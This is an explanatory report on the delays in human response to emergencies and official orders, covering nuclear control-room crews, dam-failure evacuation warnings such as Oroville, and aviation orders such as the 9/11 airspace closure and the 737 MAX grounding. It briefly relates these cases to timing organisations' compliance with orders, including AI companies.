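Suppose the time required averages 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, and the time available averages 30. Comparing only the averages gives a margin of 10 minutes but leaves out the chance that the crew runs out of time. That chance is 2.3% if the time available is exactly 30 minutes, and 10% if it has a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The chance is higher still when the conditions that bring damage sooner also slow the crew down, as thick smoke might. A correlation of −0.5 between the two times raises it to 15%.

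*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that analysts typically reduce the time required to one number, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, which can hide differences among crews and plant conditions. Using a single value for the time available has a similar effect. In one IDHEAS-ECA analysis of a confined-space hazard, NRC analysts used a normal distribution for the time required but a fixed 60 seconds for the time available.

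IDHEAS-ECA also allows for crews that have enough time and still get it wrong. The analyst estimates a second probability, Pc, from conditions such as staffing, training, fatigue and the quality of the information the crew receives. The total chance of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

With Pt at 10% and Pc at 2%, it is 11.8%.

The method's accuracy depends on its two distributions, and there is little data on how crews' times vary. The NRC has compiled 27 tables of human-performance data for the IDHEAS methods, two of which concern the uncertainty of time required. It has also paid for an elicitation in which experts described good practice and pitfalls in estimating time required and time available. The NRC has begun to use IDHEAS-ECA in its own assessments and is exploring whether to replace an older method, SPAR-H, with it.

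### Six experts and a factor of two

In 2004 the NRC needed to estimate how much longer an action takes in an emergency than in a drill. It was drafting a rule on what operators may do by hand outside the control room after a fire, such as pulling fuses or closing valves. A plant could time a demonstration of the action, but a real fire might add smoke, water on the floor, a stuck handwheel or a frightened operator. NRC staff searched for data on the difference and found almost nothing they could use, only scattered warnings. For one complex action, people had estimated 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. The THERP handbook says that actual times may well be double what people estimate.

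The NRC therefore convened six experts for two meetings, in April and May. One was an independent consultant on fire and flood risk. The others worked for the NRC as inspectors, risk analysts, engineers or psychologists, and at least one of them had been a senior reactor operator. The organisers described a scenario and the response time a plant had demonstrated, and each expert privately estimated how many minutes a real fire might add. They then explained their reasons and, in the first scenario, privately gave a second estimate.

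| Action | Time in the demonstration | Experts' estimates for a real fire | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull fuses before a fire can open the reactor's relief valves | 9 minutes | 18 to 27 minutes | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Pull the fuses after the valves have opened | 4.5 minutes (11.5 for one expert, who included finding the fire) | 12 to 29.5 minutes | 2.1 to 6.6 |
| Switch to a second cooling system | 24 minutes | 28 to 46 minutes | 1.2 to 1.9 |
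| The same, with three valves already wrongly closed | 32 minutes | 43 to 60 minutes | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The panel decided that a plant could rely on an action if the time available was at least twice the demonstrated time. This factor of two was higher than any of the ratios in the last two scenarios, partly because the experts wanted to leave time for operators to notice and correct their own mistakes. They also set conditions that reduced what the factor had to cover. Staff had to start the demonstration as far away as was reasonable, wearing breathing apparatus if they were likely to need it, and the time available had to be based on the worst credible fire.

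In the first scenario, the experts' initial estimates of the extra time ranged from 1 to 30 minutes, and their revised estimates from 9 to 18. The median rose only from about nine minutes to ten, so the discussion mainly reduced disagreement. Some of this was probably learning, since the experts pointed out factors that others had missed, but some may have been deference, a risk the NRC acknowledges. We can't tell how well calibrated the panel was, because the organisers asked no seed questions and each expert gave a single number instead of a range.

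The aim was "a high confidence of a low probability of failure", for example 95% confidence that the chance of failure was no more than 1%. Whether doubling the demonstrated time achieves this depends on how much crews' times vary. If their times are lognormal and the demonstrated time is the median, doubling it gives a 1% chance of failure when σ is about 0.3, but a 12% chance when σ is 0.6, as in the example above. A demonstration under deliberately difficult conditions should take longer than the median, which would lower the chance of failure, but the panel did not estimate by how much.

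The NRC later abandoned the rule. NUREG-1852 keeps the elicitation as an appendix to illustrate how to think about the extra time, and says plants need not always use a factor of two.

### Fourteen crews in the Halden simulator

A simulator can test such estimates directly. The Halden Reactor Project in Norway runs one that reproduces a full control room, and an international group used it between 2007 and 2011 to check the main methods. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* summarises the results. Fourteen licensed crews, all from the same plant, each worked through four emergencies. Thirteen teams of analysts used THERP, SPAR-H and several other methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at each task and why. The analysts submitted their predictions before seeing the crews' results, and the crews did not know in advance which emergencies they would face.

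Two of the emergencies began with a burst tube in a steam generator, a heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. The crew has to find the leaking generator, isolate it, and cool and depressurise the reactor. The other two began when the steam generators lost their water supply. If the crew cannot restore it, they have to cool the reactor directly by opening relief valves and pumping in cold water, a last resort called "bleed and feed". Each emergency had a straightforward version and one with misleading or missing instrument readings.

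| Task | What the crew could see | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator in time | Normal readings | 1 of 14 |
| | No radiation readings, and a broken steam pipe as well | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | All water-level gauges working | 0 of 10 |
| | Two of three gauges stuck too high | 7 of 10 |
| Within five minutes, close a backup valve behind a leaking relief valve | Indicator shows the relief valve open | 0 of 7 |
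| | Indicator shows the relief valve closed | 7 of 7 |

Because of simulator faults, only ten crews produced usable results for the loss of water. For the relief valve, half of the crews had one version of the indicator and half had the other.

"Failed" here usually means that a crew missed a time limit, and some limits were stricter than safety required. Every crew eventually found and isolated the leaking generator. The counts also depend on where the limit is set. In the straightforward version, one crew exceeded the limit and four more finished with less than two minutes left, so a limit two minutes shorter would have raised the failure rate from 7% to 36%.

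Crews with the same training and procedures worked at very different speeds. In the harder version of the burst-tube scenario, they reached the instruction to lower the reactor's pressure between 29 and 59 minutes after the rupture. Lowering it then took between two and sixteen minutes, with an average of six. The slowest crew had spent five minutes in a meeting about a faulty pump.

### How well the analysts predicted the crews

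As a group, the analysts got the broad order of difficulty right. They gave higher failure probabilities to the versions with misleading instruments, and their average ranking of the four hardest tasks after the burst tube matched the crews' results. But their probabilities for the same task typically differed by a factor of about ten for the loss of water and up to 100 for the burst tube, even after excluding each task's highest and lowest predictions.

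Their most serious error was that many teams gave much too low a chance of failure for the hardest tasks, which were isolating the generator without radiation readings and noticing the leaking valve behind a "closed" indicator. ASEP, a simplified relative of THERP that estimates diagnosis failures from a time curve, was one method that gave too low a chance. On the THERP curve, the chance of not diagnosing a single, clearly signalled event within 25 minutes is well under 1%. The crews faced two faults at once with key readings missing, and the time available does not measure that added difficulty.

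Many analysts were too pessimistic about what crews would do after letting the steam generators run dry. All seven crews that did so still started bleed and feed four to 24 minutes later, soon enough to prevent damage to the reactor core. Most teams of analysts had followed the usual practice of assuming that a crew that has just failed is likely to fail again. But once the generators were empty, the level readings became flat lines, which made it easier for crews to see that the gauges were broken. An analyst who estimates a response in stages should therefore ask what new information people will have at each stage.

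No method was best throughout, and none gave consistently cautious results. This matters to regulators, who sometimes use a simple method as a first screen because they assume its results will be cautious.

Fourteen crews are too few to show whether the predictions for easy tasks are accurate. If no crew fails, the true chance of failure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.01% and 13%, a range that fits almost every prediction. The study can show that a low estimate for a hard task was wrong, but it can't confirm one for an easy task. The crews also worked with three people instead of their usual larger team, and on computer screens instead of the panels they knew. The smaller team made it harder to monitor the water levels, so the same crews might have done better in their own control rooms.

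The study did not test whether different analysts using the same method reach the same answer. Two teams used SPAR-H, but comparing two teams cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people applying it. The NRC found reasons to expect disagreement. Many methods ask the analyst to choose and weight "performance-shaping factors" such as stress, training or complexity, but give little guidance on how to do so. Other methods have analysts write detailed accounts of how a crew might fail. These accounts often described the crews' actual difficulties well, but turning them into a probability takes expert judgment, and two analysts who agree on how a crew might fail may still choose different numbers. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-on study in the United States in which more than one team used each method,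 so that the two effects could be separated. Teams using the same method came to different results, partly because they interpreted its instructions differently.

### Where the estimates weaken

Analysts can estimate control-room response times largely because most of the decisions have been made beforehand. Crews follow a written procedure that specifies the action for each reading, so the analyst mainly has to estimate how long they take to recognise the reading and carry out the instruction. The reactor usually shuts down automatically, and if it does not, the operators have the authority to shut it down without asking the company. Crews also practise the procedures. The Halden crews trained on the burst-tube procedure twice a year, but on bleed and feed only once every six years. No crew failed at the easiest step of the burst-tube procedure, which was stopping the emergency water injection.

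A timely response also depends on a clear signal. In the test with the leaking relief valve, all the crews had the same procedure, training and five-minute limit. The only planned difference was whether the indicator read "open" or "closed". All seven crews that saw "open" succeeded, and all seven that saw "closed" failed. With so few crews the exact rates are uncertain, but such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

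When the signal and the procedure do not fit the situation, crews have to improvise, and their response times become much harder to predict. Under the procedure for the loss of water, crews were supposed to start bleed and feed when the levels in two steam generators fell below 12%, but two gauges were stuck above that level, so the condition could not be met. Three crews still started bleed and feed before the generators were dry, but only one of them had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had accidentally let the reactor's pressure rise, which met the procedure's other condition for starting. An analyst who recorded only success and failure would credit all three with recognising the problem. In another crew, operators suspected the gauges but their supervisor disagreed, and the crew started seven minutes too late.

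A crew that knows what to do may still delay if the action would have serious consequences for the plant. During the NRC's elicitation, the experts noted that crews may wait to see whether a fire is serious before taking precautions, although the procedure is to start as soon as there is a fire. Bleed and feed cooling has worse consequences than those precautions, because it spills radioactive water into the containment building. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all water supply to its steam generators, and its procedure called for bleed and feed. The shift supervisor held off because he expected the normal supply to return soon, and this last resort would have meant a long shutdown and clean-up. The supply did return within minutes, and the core was undamaged. A curve fitted to simulator runs would not include that hesitation, because actions in a simulator don't lead to a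 real shutdown or clean-up.

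## How long officials and the public take to act on dam and flood warnings

Operators in a nuclear control room can shut down the reactor themselves, but engineers who see that a dam may fail usually can't order an evacuation. They have to convince a sheriff or another local official, who has to reach thousands of people, and those people then decide whether to leave. The delays at each step strongly affect how many people would die if a US Army Corps of Engineers dam or levee failed, so the Corps commissioned estimates of them from two disaster researchers, John Sorensen and Dennis Mileti.

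### Three delays

Mileti and Sorensen (2015), in *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, divide the time before people act into three parts:

- **Issuance delay** runs from when officials learn of the threat until they issue the first public warning.
- **Diffusion time** runs from that warning until people receive it.
- **Protective action initiation** runs from when people receive the warning until they start to protect themselves, for example by driving away.

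Older studies often leave it unclear whether issuance delay ended when officials decided to warn people or when the message went out. *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018) therefore splits it into a decision delay and a dissemination delay. An official may decide in ten minutes and then spend half an hour writing the message and getting the alert system to work.

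In *Warning and evacuation* (1988), the same two researchers concluded that emergency services can usually warn a population in about three to four hours. That is too slow for people living just below a dam, because the water may reach them within minutes.

### How a warning spreads

People hear a warning either directly from officials or from someone who has already heard it. Sorensen and Mileti's diffusion model covers both. If bᵢ is the chance that channel i, such as television, reaches an unwarned person in one short time step, the chance that at least one channel does so is

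B = 1 − Π(1 − bᵢ)

where Π means that the terms for all the channels are multiplied together. Word of mouth depends on how many people already know. If U is the share of people still unwarned and C is a constant for how readily people pass the news on, the chance of hearing informally is C(1 − U). The share of the population newly warned in that step is then

ΔW = U × [B + C(1 − U) − B × C(1 − U)]

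The last term avoids counting people twice if they hear both ways.

Suppose that every five minutes, television reaches 10% of unwarned people and phone alerts reach 20%, which makes B 0.28. If C is 0.3, the model gives 28% of people warned after five minutes, 53% after ten and 71% after fifteen. Word of mouth adds nothing in the first five minutes because nobody has been warned at the start.

### How long people take to leave

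People who receive a warning seldom leave at once. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes how they first check with others whether the danger is real, which researchers call milling. They also gather their families and pack. For the share of people who have begun to act t minutes after being warned, Sorensen and Mileti use

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t² / (ab²))

where a and b are constants. They describe b as the median time, but under this formula the median is b√(a ln 2), which equals b only when a is about 1.44.

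They recommend four curves for planning, from A for well-prepared communities to D for unprepared ones. They also have four diffusion curves with the same letters, each with a day and a night version. A town can have a different letter in each set. The times below are calculated from the formula.

| Curve | How officials spread the warning | Planning for public response | a, b | Median time to act | Share acting within an hour |
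|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many channels, including modern ones, with frequent repeats | State of the art | 1, 25 | 21 minutes | Over 99% |
| B | Several channels, but not all the latest, with some repeats | Some progress | 1.5, 45 | 46 minutes | 69% |
| C | Traditional channels only, with some repeats | Little progress | 2, 85 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 22% |
| D | Few channels, one message | None | 2.5, 200 | 4 hours 23 minutes | 4% |

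Sorensen and Mileti based these curves on research into past warnings and on their own judgment. They know of no real evacuation as fast as curve A, which represents what they think a community could achieve with excellent planning and an obvious, serious threat. They expect most American communities to resemble B or C. If the flood arrives an hour after people hear the warning, about 31% have not yet started to leave under B, compared with about 78% under C.

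### From a questionnaire to a number of deaths

Analysts can't time a local official's response to a dam failure that hasn't happened, so they ask how well the official has prepared. Needham, Sorensen and colleagues introduce a questionnaire for estimating all three delays and apply it to an Australian dam. Sorensen and Mileti later interviewed sheriffs using a form developed from a similar checklist for emergency managers. They asked about warning plans, standard procedures and flood maps, who makes the decision, and whether it needs political approval. They used other sources to find out whether each county had written messages in advance, agreed how agencies would contact one another, and set thresholds for issuing a warning.

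Analysts still have to use judgment to turn the answers into a delay. *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* (2019), a chapter written for the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, tells them to start from the moment the dam's owner would recognise that failure is likely. They then estimate how long an evacuation order would take to pass from the owner to the emergency agency and on to the public, using published research and advice from specialists in that research, the dam's operators and local emergency managers.

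In a hypothetical example, a county has a clear decision-maker but no prepared messages. An analyst estimates that deciding whether to warn would take 20 to 50 minutes and sending the warning would take another 15 to 45. The analyst treats every value in each range as equally likely and the two delays as independent. The total is then 35 to 95 minutes, and the warning has a 35% chance of going out within an hour. If prepared messages would save 15 minutes, that chance rises to 78%.

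The Corps uses such estimates in HEC-LifeSim, a computer model that simulates individual people as the water spreads. The Corps' *Welcome to LifeSim* lists issuance, diffusion and protective action among the model's inputs, along with the flood and the loss of shelter. According to the Corps' *Emergency Planning Data*, users can enter either a single diffusion curve or a range, from which the model draws a new curve for each run. The same page gives an example in which half the population acts within eight minutes of the first alert. Analysts should not treat this example as a default, because even curve A takes 21 minutes to reach that point.

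In each run, HEC-LifeSim moves people along the roads, including through traffic jams, and records where they are when the water arrives. It then checks whether their building or vehicle would withstand the flood, assigns them to a high-hazard or low-hazard zone, and applies that zone's death rate from past floods. Many runs produce a distribution of death tolls.

A much simpler calculation shows why the model samples delays instead of using an average. Suppose a flood will reach 1,000 people two hours after the county learns of the threat. Everyone hears the warning as soon as it goes out, people act according to curve B, and the flood kills one in ten of those who have not left when it arrives.

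| Issuance delay | Time left to act | People still there | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 122 | 12 |
| 65 minutes | 55 minutes | 369 | 37 |
| 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 744 | 74 |

If the three delays are equally likely, the average is 41 deaths, slightly more than the 37 an analyst would get by using only the average delay. The range of 12 to 74 deaths matters more, and it comes entirely from how quickly officials issue the warning.

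### The Oroville evacuation

In February 2017, Sorensen and Mileti were able to compare their curves with a real evacuation. After an exceptionally wet winter in northern California, water tore a hole in the main spillway of Oroville Dam, the concrete chute that carries excess water away. The dam's operator, the state Department of Water Resources, reduced the flow down the chute, and on 11 February the reservoir began to spill over an emergency spillway that had never been used, eroding the hillside below. If the erosion reached the base of the emergency spillway, the structure might collapse and release a wave up to 30 feet high.

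Sorensen and Mileti reconstructed the next day from documents and interviews with the sheriffs, the operator and federal officials. The earlier times are approximate.

| Sunday 12 February | Event |
|---|---|
| Late morning | Geologists notice the erosion moving towards the spillway faster than expected |
| 2:00 pm | They become worried about the spillway and estimate that the erosion could reach its base in two hours |
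| 3:00 pm | The incident commander sees photographs of the erosion |
| 3:30 pm | The Butte County sheriff, Kory Honea, joins a meeting about the danger |
| 3:50 pm | Honea decides to evacuate |
| 4:10 pm | The operator starts sending the order to 161 contacts at other agencies |
| 4:21 pm | The sheriff's office issues the first public evacuation order |
| 4:35 pm | The National Weather Service sends a phone alert to three counties |

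Honea was at the command post largely by chance, having stopped to thank the staff on his way home because he thought the incident was nearly over. He was standing behind the incident commander when the commander asked whether the sheriff knew about the erosion. At the meeting, a dam safety official said that the erosion was advancing by 30 feet an hour and had about 30 feet to go. Honea asked whether anyone there could give him "a reason not to evacuate," and nobody could.

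By Sorensen and Mileti's definition, Butte County's issuance delay was 51 minutes, from 3:30 to 4:21. The delay was 2 hours and 21 minutes if measured from when the geologists became worried. If the erosion had continued at the rate reported at the meeting, it would have reached the spillway at about 4:50, half an hour after the public order, but the spillway held and no flood followed.

Two counties further downstream also had to decide.

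| County | Officials told | Decision | First public message | Total issuance delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butte | 3:30 pm | 3:50 pm | 4:21 pm | 51 minutes |
| Yuba | 4:00 pm | 4:45 pm | 5:33 pm | 93 minutes |
| Sutter | 5:00 pm | 5:50 pm | 6:03 pm | 63 minutes |

Butte's decision took 20 minutes, less than half as long as the others', because the water would have arrived there first and the sheriff was in the room with the experts. Butte then took 31 minutes to send the message. Sorensen and Mileti think that having a message prepared would probably have cut 15 to 20 minutes from that. Yuba took 48 minutes to send its message after deciding, partly because its alert system malfunctioned. Sutter took only 13, since its system worked and it could adapt the message Butte had already sent.

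### When residents heard and left

Months later, the researchers mailed a questionnaire to 5,000 households, and 835 replied. The answers do not match the official timeline well. Just over half of the Butte households said they received their first evacuation message that Sunday before the sheriff's office issued one.

Some households that reported a first message before 4:21 may have been counting an earlier warning. The sheriff had asked residents on 9 and 11 February to be ready to leave, and the news had covered the dam all week. Some could also have counted a worried phone call from a relative. But others had probably misremembered. About 20% of Butte households gave the time as exactly 4:00 or 4:15, which suggests that they received a message after 4:21 and rounded the time down. Some may have reported what they thought they should have done.

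People prepared before they left, even with a wave possibly an hour away. In Butte, 68% of those warned packed belongings, 38% gathered their families and 91% sought more information from other people. 67% of Butte households evacuated, or 83% after excluding those who stayed because they thought their home was outside the danger area. Among those who left that Sunday, 44% said they had gone before the official order.

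### How well the general curves fit

Sorensen and Mileti call the results a partial validation. Their formulas reproduced the middle of the Butte evacuation fairly well but underestimated how many people heard the warning and left early. They designed the formulas for emergencies that unfold within four hours with little or no earlier warning, but people at Oroville had been hearing about the danger for days.

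The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the constants and starting times after seeing the data. The diffusion model most resembled curve B when they started it at 4 pm. It resembled curve C when they started it at 10 am and stretched its timescale by a factor of three. The resemblance to B was also loose, since the word-of-mouth constant was 0.025, compared with 0.08 in the daytime planning curve. An analyst in January 2017 would not have known which curve or starting time to use for Oroville.

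Their best match for the time between a household's first warning and its departure implies a median of about 29 minutes, shorter than curve B's 46 minutes. But 32% of the Butte households that left that day reported leaving before they received any warning, which gives them a negative delay. If some of them misremembered when they were warned, the true median would be different.

The evacuation could not test HEC-LifeSim's estimates of deaths, because there was no flood. In a 2017 conference paper, Risher and colleagues compared a levee-failure model with a flood in Joso, Japan. Comparing total deaths would show whether a model's total is about right, but the total can be right even when two of the delays behind it are wrong. If a model sets the warning 20 minutes too early and the delay before people leave 20 minutes too long, the errors may cancel out in one flood and not in the next.

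### What slows officials down

At Oroville, nobody had agreed beforehand how much erosion would justify an evacuation. Decision-makers at the top of the dam discussed when the situation would count as an emergency and who had the power to declare one. The mobile signal was poor, so experts sometimes had to travel between the dam and the command post to talk. The only flood map at the command post showed what would happen if the whole dam failed, rather than the emergency spillway alone, so Sheriff Honea had to estimate which areas to evacuate.

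The Bureau of Reclamation notes that officials also often weigh the chance of a disaster against the loss of public trust if they order an unnecessary evacuation. At Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976, muddy water was flowing from the hillside beside the dam shortly after 7 am, but officials ordered the evacuation only 30 minutes to an hour before the breach had fully developed. If the full breach refers to the collapse of the dam's crest at 11:57, roughly four hours passed between the muddy leak and the order. More than 30,000 people still got out, and 11 died. It helped that the dam failed at midday on a Saturday and that the nearest town was more than eight miles away. In Colombia, officials played down the risk of a volcanic mudflow to the people of Armero, and about 22,000 people died.

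Hurricanes provide better data on how much officials differ in when they act, because many local governments receive the same national warning. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* uses records collected after storms to compare when local officials issued evacuation warnings. Nearly 30% did so before the National Hurricane Center's hurricane warning, and 5% waited more than 25 hours after it. Most of the evacuation warnings came within a 40-hour window. Places further from the storm had good reason to wait, so the spread doesn't only reflect hesitation. Hurricanes also take days to arrive, which gives officials far more time to delay than Honea had.

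Mileti and Sorensen recommend that dam operators and emergency managers agree on written triggers in advance. In their sample table, residents should prepare to evacuate if seepage is cloudy or increasing, and leave if a sinkhole is growing rapidly. Under that table, people below Teton Dam would have begun preparing soon after 7 am. At Oroville, a rule to evacuate once experts expected the erosion to reach the spillway within two hours would have applied at 2 pm, almost two hours before Honea's decision. However, that rule is easy to choose with hindsight, and evacuating earlier would also lead to more unnecessary evacuations.

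### Whether the questionnaire can predict the decision

The questionnaire is better suited to estimating the dissemination delay than the decision delay. A county that has prepared messages and tested its alert system should get a warning out sooner once someone has decided to issue it. But a sheriff's answers about maps and contact lists reveal little about decision uncertainties, such as how much evidence he will want before telling thousands of people to leave their homes. Sorensen and Mileti think Butte County's warning would have been later if Honea had gone straight home that Sunday, but the county's answers would have been the same.

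Questions about who has authority and whether there are agreed triggers are more relevant to the decision to warn, because the answers show whether an official would have to settle those matters during the emergency. The answers can't show whether the official would follow the plan, and the Bureau of Reclamation cautions that there is no assurance that anyone will issue a warning as a plan directs. It would be safer to use the questionnaire to estimate the time from decision to public message, and to give officials specific scenarios to estimate how long they would take to decide. Scenarios could also work with AI companies.

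A checklist may predict little in a single case. Among the downstream counties, Yuba's issuance delay was half an hour longer than Sutter's, even though Yuba had standard alert procedures, clearly defined authority and assigned responsibilities, and Sorensen and Mileti recorded none of these for Sutter. Sorensen and Mileti point out that three counties are too few to estimate the effect of any factor.

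It is uncertain which of the two counties had the shorter issuance delay. Sutter's sheriff recalled first hearing about the evacuation from the dam's operator at around 5 pm, which makes his county's delay 63 minutes. But in Sorensen and Mileti's account, Honea phoned both downstream sheriffs soon after his decision, and Yuba's sheriff said his call came at 4 pm. If Sutter's sheriff also heard at 4 pm, his county's delay was 123 minutes, which is longer than Yuba's.

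Sorensen and Mileti say that issuance delay has rarely been measured systematically or even recorded. In a conference abstract, Sorensen (2015) noted that few studies have tried to quantify how warning systems perform. Sorensen and Mileti call their own Oroville times best estimates. The sheriffs gave their first interviews five months after the evacuation, when they already knew that the spillway had held.

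Such records can easily omit cases with no warning, because those cases have no issuance delay to measure. When St. Francis Dam in California collapsed around midnight in March 1928, the dam keeper died without alerting anyone, and the county sheriff's office downstream did not hear of the collapse until 1:20 am. By then the water had destroyed a powerhouse 1.4 miles below the dam, where 28 workers lived with their families. Three people there survived. The chance that no warning is issued needs a separate estimate, as does the chance that a shutdown never ends.

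## Orders to stop and urgent alerts in aviation, cybersecurity and public health

Aviation regulators and government cybersecurity agencies give their orders to organisations, which usually obey, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A sheriff who orders an evacuation, by contrast, depends on thousands of residents deciding to leave. Records of orders to organisations often show when an official decided and when the recipients complied, so an analyst can time the decision and the compliance separately.

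### Landing every aircraft on 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, issued increasingly broad orders and finally told every civil aircraft to land. The times below come mostly from the trade publication AIN (2007) and *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), a government archivist's account.

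| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 am | First plane hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:03 | Second plane hits |
| 9:06 | The FAA's New York centre stops take-offs in its own airspace |
| 9:08 | The same centre tells planes in the air to leave that airspace |
| 9:26 | The FAA stops all take-offs in the country |
| 9:37 | Third plane hits the Pentagon |
| 9:45 | The FAA orders every civil aircraft to land at the nearest airport |
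| 12:16 pm | The airspace is clear of commercial and private flights |

The decision to land all aircraft came 42 minutes after the second crash and eight minutes after the third. Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, said that he gave the order. In the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003), he explained that one crash is an accident, two are a pattern and three are "a program". Benedict Sliney, who had started work that day as operations manager of the FAA's command centre, told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that he gave the order himself, on his staff's advice and without going up the chain of command. Mineta may have approved an order that was already going out. The command centre had learned of the Pentagon crash from television at 9:42, so on Sliney's account the decision took about three minutes.

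Compliance took 2 hours 31 minutes, but most planes landed much sooner.

| Time since the order | Planes landed | Share of about 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 700 | 16% |
| About an hour | 3,500 | 78% |
| 2 hours 31 minutes | All | 100% |

These are Mineta's figures. Levin (2002), in *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement*, reports that almost 75% of the planes landed within an hour. If the first 700 planes took ten minutes to land and the next 2,800 landed at a steady rate, half of the planes had landed about 38 minutes after the order.

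The shares are uncertain because sources disagree on how many planes were flying. AIN lists official counts from 4,300 to 4,873, and the animation of FAA data in Snopes' *Does This Video Show US Air Traffic on Sept. 11, 2001?* (2019) peaks at around 4,050, so 3,500 landings could be 72% to 86% of the total. FlightGlobal reported an early figure from Mineta of only 2,100 airliners on the ground within two hours, but that count was probably incomplete.

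The finishing time is also uncertain. AIN gives the official time as 2:16 pm, probably a misprint for 12:16, since the article contrasts it with field reports of landings as late as 2:07. If those reports are right, the last planes on the mainland landed more than four hours after the order. A few late landings hardly change the median response time but can nearly double the time to full compliance.

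### Familiar tasks and a forgotten plan

Nobody seems to have predicted how long it would take to clear the sky on 11 September 2001. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy head, told the 9/11 Commission that the agency had never practised or modelled such a scenario. But the government had tested something similar in September 1962. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* recounts that the air force launched 319 training jets from unannounced locations, and controllers had to bring them down at airports far from the big cities. They landed all 56 jets over Canada within 49 minutes and all 263 over the United States within 72 minutes. Air & Space magazine's *The Day Nobody Flew* says controllers soon stopped practising, and everyone had forgotten the procedure by 2001.

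An analyst who doubled the 1962 result, as the nuclear regulator's panel did with its fire drills, would have predicted 144 minutes. The official time in 2001 was 151 minutes. The close match is mostly luck, because controllers in 2001 had about 17 times as many planes to land, and in 1962 the airlines had cancelled their flights weeks ahead to leave room for the exercise. Still, the 1962 exercise would have shown that landing the planes was likely to take hours rather than days.

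The controllers were quick because each of them was doing a familiar job. On a normal day they divert about 20 flights an hour because of storms or emergencies. In the first 15 minutes after the order they diverted more than 1,100, about 220 times the usual rate, but each call to a pilot was much like any other. Sliney said he had also used take-off bans before, and that only the scale of the earlier one that day was new.

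A written plan also existed but was of little help. In 1971 the FAA and NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, had agreed a procedure for clearing the skies in a military emergency. According to AIN, FAA officials at the time probably didn't know about it. NORAD's commander, Ralph Eberhart, did, but he refused to use it as written. The plan was designed for an attack by Soviet bombers, so it required switching off the navigation aids that airliners needed to land. It would also have given control of more than 4,000 planes to the military, which could not keep them apart with its radars. Eberhart put a modified version into effect at around 11 am, when most of the planes had already landed.

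The FAA could reach thousands of pilots within minutes that morning, but it was slow when it had to pass information outside its usual channels. Its staff knew for 39 minutes that hijackers had taken over a fourth plane, United 93, before anyone told the military, and by then the plane had crashed in Pennsylvania. Belger had assumed that the military command centre was listening to the FAA's open line for hijackings, as it had throughout his 30-year career, and he did not check. At 9:16 a manager in Boston asked the FAA's command centre to warn every cockpit in the country about intruders. The centre sent no such alert, and about a quarter of an hour after the request, hijackers broke into United 93's cockpit. The centre's senior manager told the Commission that he had never heard of the request.

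Several circumstances helped planes land quickly. The weather was excellent across the country, and most of the day's first flights from the West Coast had not yet left. Levin notes that 7,500 planes could have been in the air by late afternoon. Pilots had no reason to resist an order to land, and a plane whose crew missed the order would still have had to land for fuel within hours.

The closure gives us only one case of how officials decide, and it is famous because they acted. There is no matching list of times when they considered closing the airspace and decided against it, or should have considered it and did not.

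### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On the morning of Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. Dozens of regulators then had to decide, on much the same evidence, whether to ground the plane.

| Who acted | Date in March 2019 | Days after the second crash | Days after the first crash |
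|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian Airlines, for its own fleet | 10 | 0 | 132 |
| China | 11 | 1 | 133 |
| Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others | 12 | 2 | 134 |
| European Union's aviation agency | 12, in the evening | 2 | 134 |
| Canada | 13 | 3 | 135 |
| United States | 13 | 3 | 135 |

Sources disagree somewhat about how many hours the groundings took. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) lists the European Union among those that acted within 48 hours. But according to Aviation Week's *MAX crash divides US from rest of world on aviation safety calls*, the EU's agency had not acted by Tuesday evening, when 48 hours had passed. Aviation Week's figure of under 60 hours for the plane to be out of service almost everywhere fits the sequence better.

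Almost all of the delay, and almost all of the difference between countries, came from deciding whether to issue an order. The American order took effect immediately, and an airline could easily comply by cancelling the plane's next flight.

The FAA took longest because it wanted a different kind of evidence. For decades it had waited for data from a crashed plane's flight recorders and from investigators on the ground (Skift, 2019), and it first said that it had "no basis" for a grounding. Investigators found the Ethiopian recorders within a day, but FlightGlobal reported that their analysis would not begin until 15 March, so the FAA would have waited at least two more days if it had followed its usual practice. It grounded the planes on 13 March because new information from the wreckage and satellite tracking of the flight suggested that the two crashes might have a common cause, according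 to the order quoted by ATW. Canada's regulator also cited satellite data. The European agency usually follows the FAA, but this time it acted first, out of what it called an abundance of caution, Palazzo (2019) reported in Fortune.

The regulators watched one another, so their decisions were not independent. Each new grounding made it harder for the rest to keep the plane flying. ATW describes three days of "cascading groundings". If China had waited until Wednesday, several other countries might have waited too.

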